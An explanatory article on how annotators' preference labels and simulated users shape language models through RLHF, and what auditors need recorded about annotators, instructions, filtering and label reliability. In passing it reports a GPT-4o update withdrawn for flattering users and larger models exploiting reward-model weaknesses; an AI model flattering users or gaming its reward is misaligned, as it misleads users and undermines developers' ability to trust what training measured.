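# Auditing annotator preferences and simulated users in reinforcement learning from human feedback

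## How human judgements and simulated users enter a model's training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI built InstructGPT this way in 2022, with hired labellers comparing the answers, and developers still use a much altered version of the method as part of training chatbots. It matters most where there is no correct answer, such as in deciding what tone to use, how long an answer should be, when to refuse, and how readily to contradict the user.

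Some programs now judge answers in place of people, and others play the user in conversations. Outsiders can seldom see the people or the programs, although a chatbot's manners and some of its values come from them. Can anyone outside the developer check what they contributed?

### One prompt, two answers

The running example in Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on answers from many language models. Models were asked whether they knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL replied with the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check a recent source. The person judging preferred GPT-4's answer.

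An annotator is someone who judges answers for training, usually for pay. A preference label records one such judgement, and a preference dataset is a collection of prompts, candidate answers and labels. The label here records which answer won but not why. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer, more cautious and more courteous, and a model trained on thousands of labels like this one could pick up any of those traits. Annotators often also mark how much better the winner is, on five- or eight-point scales according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers generally reduce this mark to a winner and a loser before training.

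The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score. It is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

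If the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that an annotator will choose the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores would give 50%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same 73%, so a score means nothing by itself, and an auditor has to compare scores for answers to the same prompt. The formula also doesn't account for who made each choice. If 73 of 100 annotators pick Ramaphosa, the fitted gap is about one point whether the other 27 were careless or disagreed after careful thought.

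### Training towards the reward

The language model now writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to run freely, this goes wrong. The reward model is an imperfect copy of what annotators like, and the language model can drift into odd regions where the scores are high and the answers are poor. Developers therefore charge a price for drifting. In the notation that Lambert uses, lightly adapted, the objective for a prompt $x$ is

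$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $y$ is an answer it produces, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base model, meaning the model just before training against the reward begins. That model has usually already learned from worked examples to follow instructions, though many writers use "base model" only for the raw text predictor that comes out of pretraining. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the trained model's answers differ from the base model's. It is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

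A little algebra shows how much depends on $\beta$. For two answers to one prompt, the best possible solution of the objective satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)} \times e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

Take the one-point gap again, assume that the base model gives the two answers equally often, and ignore all other answers. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time, exactly as often as the annotators preferred it. With $\beta = 0.5$ it does so 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.99%. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it can still turn a preference of under three to one among annotators into something the model does almost every time. This is harmless when annotators prefer the right president, but less so when they prefer longer answers or answers that agree with them. How strongly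 training pushes towards high reward is called optimisation pressure. Two ways to raise it are to use a smaller $\beta$ and to sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the labels, most notably with direct preference optimisation (DPO), but the labels matter just as much.

### Where the feedback comes from in 2026

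Annotators are one of several sources of feedback. End users also give it when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or pick between two answers that a chatbot shows side by side. According to Lambert, such choices may train future models or only help to compare existing ones, depending on the application. User feedback helped train the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for flattering its users. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists both human-preference data and users' interactions with the model among the training data.

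An AI judge is a language model that scores answers in place of a person. The judge and the reward model are often the same thing. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), one of NVIDIA's open models, the developers used a large Qwen model that first reasons in writing about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then scores and ranks them. They had trained this judge with the method behind HelpSteer3, a dataset of human annotations. The preference data for the run also included votes from a public website where visitors compare models, and synthetic safety examples. People's judgements therefore reached the model through a judge that had already learned a great deal elsewhere. An auditor who found a bias in the resulting model would have to ask whether it came from those judgements or from the judge's earlier training.

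In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. The program compiles the model's code and runs it against tests, or compares a mathematical result with the known one. In one part of the training that *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes, the model wrote C++ solutions to 2,847 problems from past programming competitions and earned 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. Developers of reasoning models often dropped the drift penalty for this kind of training, according to *Lecture 10* of Lambert's accompanying course, so the objective above describes training on preferences better than it describes current training as a whole.

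Much of the training for mathematics and coding now uses checkable rewards. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls preferences "what we reach for when there is no right answer", and NVIDIA's recent recipes support this. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super with both kinds of reward together, sending each sample to whichever verifier or reward model suited it. It then trained several specialist models, called teachers, and merged their skills into a single student by having each teacher rate the student's answers word by word. One specialist, the "alignment teacher", learned mainly by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. It supplied 20% of the prompts in the first round of merging and 30% in the second, which aimed partly at chat quality. Human preferences thus have a clear role in this 2026 recipe, but some of their influence on the student is indirect, through the alignment teacher.

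The alignment teacher's reward was also relative. The judge compared each of the teacher's answers with a fixed answer from Gemma 4, a model from another company, Google.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as models grow larger and more capable, they increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Reward models that reason before scoring helped, but substantial failures remained, and NVIDIA's engineers built a larger one. It can also score answers against written principles, which the developers can change without retraining it. A record of the labels alone would therefore miss some of the criteria the model learned to meet.

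According to Lambert, no one outside the companies knows how much of the preference data used to train the latest models comes from people and how much comes from AI judges.

### Which user?

Developers say that they train models to serve "the user", and the word covers three different parties.

An annotator who compares answers to somebody else's prompt has to guess what the writer wanted, how much they knew and whether they would mind a correction. Having the same person write the prompt and judge the answers removes this guesswork, but people may reward an answer for agreeing with them. This creates a risk of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Lambert lists the choice between the two arrangements as an open question and credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring it.

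Real users know what they wanted from a model but rarely say whether they got it. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify users' reactions in conversations of two or more turns from WildChat, a public collection of a million logged conversations with ChatGPT. About 14% of the reactions were criticism, 1% were praise and 85% were neither. A user who sees that an answer is incomplete may rephrase the request without commenting on the answer. The figures depend on Gemini's classifications and exclude users who gave up after the first answer.

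A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation, gives the feedback, or both. Standard RLHF ends after a single answer, but training a model over a whole conversation requires someone to reply to it many thousands of times. Developers want simulated users for this because people are slow and expensive.

### The two jobs of a simulated user

One job of a simulated user is to write the user's next turn. This was its only job in an experiment in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). The simulated user received a short statement of what a real WildChat user had been trying to achieve, which another language model had extracted from the log, and wrote up to five messages to the assistant in pursuit of that aim. Two AI judges then read the finished conversation along with the statement,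 which the assistant never saw. Each judge scored the conversation with a whole number from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward.

When training uses both a simulated user and judges, the simulated user determines which situations the assistant faces and the judges decide what counts as handling them well, so an auditor has to examine each separately. If the simulated user is always clear and patient, the assistant gets no practice with a confused or irritable person, however good the judges are.

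Simulated users can also supply the feedback. Naous and colleagues built a simulator that writes the user's messages and rates the assistant's answers. Before each message, it writes a hidden assessment of the assistant's last answer: a first-person thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instruction, the type of reaction, and a brief comment if there is praise or criticism. The rating can then serve as the reward. This removes the need for separate judges, and the team cut the computation for a training run by more than half. Real users wrote the messages in the simulator's training examples, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the thoughts and ratings, inferring them from the conversations. The simulator's ratings are therefore a smaller model's imitation of how Gemini interpreted the users, rather than the users' own judgements.

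Simulated users also shape models before reinforcement learning begins. To make chat examples for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA had the language model GLM-5 write several candidate answers to a prompt and a reward model pick the best. GLM-5 then played the user and continued the conversation, following hand-written strategies such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. Nemotron was trained to imitate the final answers. An audit limited to reinforcement learning would miss this simulated user.

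Simulators also differ in how developers make them. A role-playing simulator is an ordinary assistant model with instructions to act as a user. In one of their prompts, Suh and colleagues told the model that it was role-playing a human user and should avoid being too detailed. This approach is the most common and needs no human data. To make a trained user simulator, developers take logged conversations with real users and train a model to produce the user's messages instead of the assistant's replies. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) follows that step with reinforcement learning for naturalness, using a small classifier that is repeatedly retrained to tell simulated conversations from real ones.

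Assistants used to simulate users bring habits that users lack. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants make worse simulators. It points out that developers train assistants to write complete, well-ordered text, while users make partial requests and refine them as they go.

An auditor mainly needs the prompt and the name of the underlying model for a role-playing simulator, and the training conversations for a trained one. Naous and colleagues trained their 2026 simulator on conversations from WildChat, which contains a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. They removed conversations that a moderation filter had flagged as toxic, then those not in English, then duplicates, which left about 136,000. Their simulator therefore imitates a fairly polite English speaker with the chatbot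 habits of 2023 and 2024, who may or may not resemble the people a new assistant will serve.

### Studying the process and disclosing it

Researchers can study the effects of labels and simulated users without any company's cooperation. Suh and colleagues held the judges, scoring rules and starting assistant fixed, changed only the simulated user, and released their code, models and simulated conversations so that others could repeat or dispute the work. Such an experiment shows how a given kind of simulator or label tends to affect a model, but not which kind a particular company used.

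That requires the company to disclose what it did, and companies have disclosed little. Lambert describes an unaudited gap between the specification, the data and the model's behaviour. A developer may publish how it wants its model to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, but outsiders cannot check whether the labels followed the specification or the model followed the labels. By Lambert's account, few if any open models come with their human preference data and a full description of how it was collected; NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closest. In a July 2026 summary of Gemini's training data, Google (2026) lists "human-preference data" among the data used in the later stages of training. That phrase does not specify whose preferences were used or what Google asked those people to judge.

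## Recording who the annotators are and what they were asked to judge

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether abortion is wrong, and an annotator prefers an answer that sets out the main positions neutrally to one that argues for one side. The annotator may have been applying the developer's policy of neutrality, guessing that most people would find the second answer offensive, or expressing their own belief that chatbots shouldn't take sides on abortion. The label is the same in each case, but each kind of judgment calls for different annotators and different checks.

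### What a label stands for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that annotators can play: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. For the abortion question, the developer would recruit people who are good at predicting its verdicts and ask them which answer best fits company policy. It would test them against "gold" labels written by the designers and drop annotators who often disagree with those labels. If 60 of 100 annotators choose the neutral answer and 40 choose the partisan one, the developer can treat the split as noise and keep the majority's choice. It can also overrule the majority, because the goal is to match its own view.

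When annotators' judgments serve as evidence, they report on something the designers don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether an answer describes a country's abortion law correctly. The developer would then recruit lawyers, and it makes sense to check whether they agree, because they are all judging the same fact. Taking the majority view is also defensible, based on Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose five lawyers make errors independently. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

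The evidence may instead concern what a community thinks, such as whether people in a given country would find the partisan answer offensive. The developer then needs a representative sample, or a few people who are unusually good at judging public opinion. In this case the 60–40 split is itself the finding, so reducing it to a single winner loses information, and removing annotators for disagreeing with the rest falsifies the result.

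Annotators with authority help decide how the system should behave, and their decision counts because of whom they represent. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". The developer would draw them at random from the population and ask whether the chatbot should be able to argue for one side at all. Gold labels and agreement among annotators are not suitable checks, because there is no prior right answer to match. A majority vote is the usual way to settle a 60–40 split, but Coyne leaves open whether fairness to a minority sometimes requires another rule. The developer must also agree to be bound by the decision, because even a representative panel only provides evidence about opinion if the developer can ignore it.

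Even if a developer records the 60–40 split, the trained model may not reproduce it. Under the same assumptions as in the South African example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the model would give the neutral answer 98% of the time. That is suitable when the model is meant to follow a company policy or a binding vote, but it poorly reflects a divided public.

### What goes wrong when the roles mix

Some combinations are coherent. A developer whose policy is to follow community standards should choose annotators who know the community. A jury's verdict can carry weight both because jurors are likely to be right and because the court chose them at random. Coyne argues that extension and authority can't be combined, because selecting and correcting annotators until they agree with the designers removes the independence that authority requires.

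Coyne uses the term "self-defeat" for pipelines whose parts work against each other, and OpenAI's InstructGPT is one example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, which is extension. They screened candidate annotators partly on agreement with the researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. But they also asked candidates to rate their own ability to identify speech that is sensitive for different groups, which is a qualification for giving independent evidence. At Anthropic in 2022, researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but then discussed hard cases with them on Slack. Coyne considers both conflicts minor.

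Vague instructions cause what Coyne calls fragmentation, in which annotators answer different questions. OpenAI told the InstructGPT labellers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". When judging outputs about abortion, one labeller might go by their guess at OpenAI's policy, another by their conscience and a third by their sense of what the public would accept. The reward model would then learn from a mixture of these judgements.

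Outside auditors are most concerned that a developer may misattribute its labels, presenting them as the judgement of experts or the public while controlling which annotators stay in the pool and which labels are kept. The annotators then appear partly responsible for harmful answers. Only a record of how the developer selected annotators and filtered labels would expose this.

Coyne examines the wording and design of published papers and shows that their stated aims conflict with their procedures, but does not establish how much this conflict changes the labels. Coyne suggests that unclear instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree, and calls for experiments.

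### Four records compared

Four collections of labels show what a developer can record. InstructGPT's labelling team is now of historical interest. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) at Meta built the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, to capture disagreement among people in five countries. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that NVIDIA wanted labels from specialists for training reward models.

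| | InstructGPT | PRISM | Community Alignment | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 40 contractors, mostly in the US or Southeast Asia | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions |
| Recruitment | Upwork and Scale AI | Prolific | A labelling vendor | Scale AI and Translated |
| Standard | Researchers' instructions | Own view | Own view | Detailed guidelines |
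| Source of prompts | Mostly OpenAI's customers | The annotator | A preset list or the annotator | Logs of ChatGPT users |
| Source of answers | OpenAI's models | 21 models | One Llama model | 17 models |
| People per item | Usually one | One | Ten or more for 2,582 prompts | Three to five |

### The people and their working conditions

An auditor needs to know where annotators are located for each type of task, because a total count of countries can mislead. Wang and colleagues report that HelpSteer3's annotators come from 77 countries and regions, but 85% of those who judged general prompts were in the United States, Britain or Canada. For coding, the largest groups were in the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%). The auditor also needs to know what expertise each type of task required. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA asked for relevant degrees for science questions, work experience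 for coding and fluency for other languages.

PRISM's participants all speak English, and Kirk and colleagues report that they are disproportionately White, Western and educated. Samples of 300 people each in Britain and the United States match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalisation that reuses the data, says these were the two countries where such matching was feasible.

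Meta found it hard to recruit a more representative group of annotators. Zhang and colleagues gave their vendor targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education in each country, but the vendor missed them. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were between 18 and 34. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. After a second round of recruitment, the team selected 2,215 people who roughly matched the targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but it gave up on matching education. All annotators had to read instructions and explain their choices in English, which probably excluded many people with less schooling.

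Even perfect national quotas would miss much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries, about answers to everyday requests. They scored each person's choices on two scales that political scientists use to compare cultures, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. People differed widely within each country, and the scales explained little of the difference between countries. A record should link each label to an individual under a pseudonym, as PRISM does, because country alone is a poor guide to a person's values.

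Annotators' judgments can also differ by vendor. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts, while Translated's, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers to them closer in quality. Without the vendor's name beside each label, an auditor could mistake a difference in training for a difference between languages.

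Pay and time affect how much care a person can take. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a survey and six conversations that took 70 minutes in total on average, so each conversation averaged less than 12 minutes. Meta's vendor paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Wang and colleagues don't give rates for HelpSteer3, but they report that Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and local living costs, and that active annotators at Translated earn at least their local minimum wage. HelpSteer3 annotators read roughly 1,000 words for the average item and must also justify each answer's helpfulness score in writing. A record should include the time allowed and the time spent, since annotators in a hurry may judge an answer by its appearance.

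These accounts of working conditions come from the vendors and their customers. Annotators can better say whether the criteria made sense and whether they had time to apply them. Coyne recommends interviewing them about how they experience the work.

### The instructions and their revisions

Meta and NVIDIA gave their annotators nearly opposite instructions. Meta told its annotators to disregard what the company might value, in instructions that began "Personal Opinion Only". NVIDIA told its annotators to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that" when they explained a choice. They had to rank answers first by overall helpfulness, then by correctness and completeness, then by clarity. Length and complexity could count only when everything else was equal, and a separate rule was to lean slightly towards the shorter of two tied answers. In Coyne's terms, Meta's labels suit evidence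 about opinion, while NVIDIA's combine extension with specialists' evidence about facts. Merging the two datasets would produce the fragmentation Coyne warns about, even if every annotator followed the instructions.

A single line of instruction to labellers may change how a model behaves. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused such hedging by telling labellers to reward epistemic humility (openness about what one doesn't know). They didn't test this by removing the instruction, but nobody could have suspected it without knowing what the labellers were told.

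Annotators may have received instructions beyond the published guidelines. The InstructGPT researchers, for example, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. A complete record would include those answers, with the date of each revision. Dates also matter because facts change. NVIDIA told annotators to judge answers by what was true at the end of July 2024, so an answer that said Spain had won three European football championships was out of date, because Spain had won a fourth that month.

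### Prompts, answers and the screen

A dataset's prompts determine which questions it can be used to settle. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold two conversations about something people in their community would disagree on, so PRISM could easily include the abortion question. Meta told the Llama model that generated its preset prompts to avoid politics, health and civil rights, but annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts. NVIDIA's annotators for HelpSteer3 had to skip any request for medical or legal advice, so a reward model trained only on that dataset would have to extrapolate if a user asked for advice about an abortion.

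A gap in the training prompts can affect how a model answers. For example, when InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues thought it accepted the false premise because few of its training prompts contained one.

An auditor also needs to know who wrote the rest of the conversation. Many HelpSteer3 items have several turns from real conversations with ChatGPT. NVIDIA wanted no ChatGPT text in its dataset, so it kept the users' messages and had other models rewrite the replies in between. A user's second message may therefore respond to an answer that no longer appears. Wang and colleagues read about a hundred of these conversations and found that few were unnatural, but annotators sometimes have to infer what a user wanted from a conversation containing replies the user never saw.

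Annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, but if every candidate is secular, the labels can't record this difference. When the team sampled sets of four answers from current models, only 15% of the sets contained at least one answer with traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

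To test whether this affects training, they had an AI judge pick the answer to each PRISM prompt that best expressed a chosen value, such as tradition. They then trained two Llama models on the judge's choices with DPO and had the same judge compare each trained model with its original. With PRISM's original answers, the trained models won between 52% and 63% of the comparisons, depending on the value and the model. With the deliberately diverse answers, they won between 64% and 96%. The prompts and the judge were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the candidate answers. PRISM's original answers came from 21 different models, so using many models doesn't guarantee a real choice between answers. The experiment covers only the two broad scales of values from the survey and gives little evidence about whether diverse answers help with other kinds of preference.

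The interface also shapes the labels. PRISM's participants saw up to four answers and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that hid the underlying score. The models were told to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. Meta's annotators picked one answer out of four, and NVIDIA's compared two on a six-step scale with an extra option for rejecting both. Meta's instructions included a reminder that the page had two scroll bars, and someone who missed the second might have judged an answer without reading its end.

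### Labels before merging, and AI help

A dataset's creators can remove most of the disagreement between annotators before releasing it. NVIDIA collected three to five labels for each HelpSteer3 item, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). It kept the three labels closest to each other and averaged them. If five annotators gave −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, this procedure would keep 1, 2 and 2, and the average would round to 2. The merged label would then show a clear preference for the second answer, although two of the five annotators preferred the first. NVIDIA also dropped items on which even the three closest labels were far apart, and items that any annotator had marked as having no valid answer.

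Wang and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.89 (1 is perfect), which they credit partly to filtering. Filtering is reasonable if the labels are evidence about facts, since an outlier may well be a mistake. But if the question were whether a chatbot should take sides on abortion, the same filtering would remove the minority's labels and make the rest look like a consensus. An auditor therefore needs the individual labels, including the discarded ones, and the rule for discarding them.

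Removing people raises the same problem as removing labels. Meta dropped more than 350 annotators for failing quality checks. In one check, annotators saw four answers to a request for a science essay, three of which were about unrelated topics such as a Mediterranean cruise. Failing that check is a sign of inattention, whatever the annotator's values. Auditors also graded annotators' written explanations, and Meta removed people whose explanations were repeatedly poor. This could penalise someone who judges carefully but writes English badly, so the record should count removals by reason and by group.

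If an annotator asks a chatbot which answer is better, the label reflects the chatbot's judgment instead of the annotator's. NVIDIA banned annotators from using such tools but let them search the web to check facts, and its vendors took measures to enforce the ban. Meta removed annotators whom it suspected of using AI to write their explanations. It is hard for outsiders to verify that annotators followed a ban, so a record should state how the developer looked for violations and how many it found.

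### Whose preferences should count

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, say that the organisation that builds an application has to answer whose preferences it included and how it weighed them. One possible answer is that the developer's own standard should govern. Coyne grants that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak, and that using their own standard makes clear who is responsible for the results. This approach is also practical, as Ouyang and colleagues kept their team of annotators small so that they could communicate closely with it.

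Many people seem content with the kind of answer that results. In Meta's survey, each person chose between three hand-picked answers with different values and a Llama model's default answer. Americans chose the default 61% of the time and Indians 35% of the time. People may have chosen it partly for its style or quality, but a developer could fairly cite the American figure, though less easily the Indian one, against the idea that users are demanding more variety.

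A house standard would let a few designers decide for everyone who uses the product or lives with its effects, which Coyne considers elitist and paternalistic. The designers may also draw on a narrower group of people than they realise. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list, and the first people on that list were OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that neither their contractors nor their customers represented everyone the model might affect.

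Somebody has to decide which population the annotators should represent: a chatbot's customers, those customers' users, or everyone its answers affect. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that any one system could satisfy all of these groups. They suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values, but noted that such models might still affect the rest of society. A representative sample also has no influence unless a developer acts on its judgements. Meta told its annotators that their input would "help shape the future of AI-generated content", but that depends on how developers use the dataset.

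A developer can also consult the public about the standard and have annotators or an AI judge apply it, as OpenAI did in 2025 with its Model Spec. Coyne discusses a related method, Collective Constitutional AI, in which a body chosen to represent the public selects the principles that a language model then applies. Consulting people about the standard avoids recruiting a representative sample for every comparison. It gives the public authority only if the developer has agreed in advance to adopt what people decide, so an auditor would want to see the responses, the changes that followed and the reasons for rejecting other suggestions.

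Coyne would have different people judge different kinds of questions. The developer would decide matters of style, qualified people would check facts such as medication doses, a sample of the community would report what it finds offensive, and a representative body would settle political controversies. This is more convincing than one rule for every question, though some questions belong in two of these groups. Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is also a factual question, but under Coyne's proposal a representative panel could vote to have the chatbot withhold the answer.

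## Testing whether annotators' labels are stable preferences

An auditor can learn from a full record who chose between two answers and under what instructions. The auditor then needs to establish whether the labels are reliable, meaning that the same person would make the same choice again, and whether they are valid, meaning that the choice measures what the developer meant it to measure. An annotator who always picks the longer answer is reliable, but the labels are not valid if the developer wanted to know which answer was more accurate. If an annotator's choices change from day to day for no reason, they can't be valid measures of anything that stays the same.

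### What agreement between annotators shows

Developers usually report how often different annotators agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for example, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them picked the same report 71.4% of the time. Their kappa was 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was higher for law than for the arts. These figures can't show whether the experts who disagreed had stable but different preferences or would have changed their own answers a week later.

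Annotators can disagree with one another and still be individually consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. They agreed only weakly about overall similarity, scoring 0.37 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet when they rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the two answers in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. One point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, but most of the disagreement in this study seems to have come from differences between annotators rather than from individuals changing their ratings.

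High agreement can also be uninformative, since annotators will agree if they all favour longer answers or all approve everything. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use what they know about a user, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0, because anyone who accepts everything would have matched the second annotator just as often.

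### Asking the same person twice

The direct way to test whether labels are reliable is to ask annotators the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of these people judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. They kept their preference 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". A move to "about the same" counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal.

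With only 75 repeats, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 57% to 79%, even if all the repeats were independent. The researchers still acted on the result by building and testing their reward model on the "much better" labels alone, which left 291 of the 673 pairs with a clear winner. Developers who reduce every mark to a winner and a loser weight firm choices the same as choices the annotator might well not repeat.

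### Four kinds of response

Survey researchers have studied unstable answers since the 1960s. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same policy questions at different times, many of their later answers were almost unrelated to their earlier ones. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to annotation and sorts responses into four types.

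A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to choose something. A person forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so different wording can change it. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a misread scale or an unread response. A genuine preference reflects what the person values or likes, though it may not be fully formed. Ghafouri and colleagues would drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, change how developers ask about constructed preferences, fix the task when it produces artifacts, and train only on what remains.

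They propose four tests for telling these types apart.

| Test | What the annotator judges | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The same item at a later time | A non-attitude |
| Framing | The same request in different words | A constructed preference |
| Order | The same two answers in reverse order | A hurried choice, or too much weight on whichever came first |
| Cross-item | Different items that involve the same value | No settled position, or a real view still forming |

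### What they found in PRISM

PRISM's creators didn't deliberately repeat items, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for accidental repeats using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. They found 683 pairs in which the same annotator had scored answers to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of the pairs (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

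This figure doesn't measure how often people contradicted themselves, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers as well as identical prompts. In nearly all the others, the annotator had scored two different answers to one prompt, and liking one more than the other isn't inconsistent. In an appendix table, 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold are counted as inconsistent. A count that matches only the prompts will include many ordinary comparisons between different answers.

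The better evidence comes from 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching. One person gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced one time and evasive the next.

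Ghafouri and colleagues read the 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. This result is partly built into the method, since one criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. The classification can't distinguish a person with no opinion about a greeting from one who moved the slider carelessly. Some prompts were follow-up messages, such as thanks for advice, so the earlier conversation may have affected the score. Because the researchers classified only inconsistent cases, their counts can't be used to estimate how common each type is in PRISM as a whole.

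### What they found in PluriHarms

The second dataset contains ratings of prompts rather than of answers. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 according to how harmful a helpful and accurate reply would be. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold and found seven pairs of related prompts. Up to 100 people rated each pair, which gave 673 comparisons. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of them (35.7%).

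Embeddings capture subject matter better than they capture harm. In one of the seven pairs, both prompts ask for a story about children tormenting a cat, but the second also asks for the cat's injuries and decline. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that one prompt was worse in four of the pairs. About 106 of the 240 differences came from people who rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected, so 35.7% is an overestimate of the problem.

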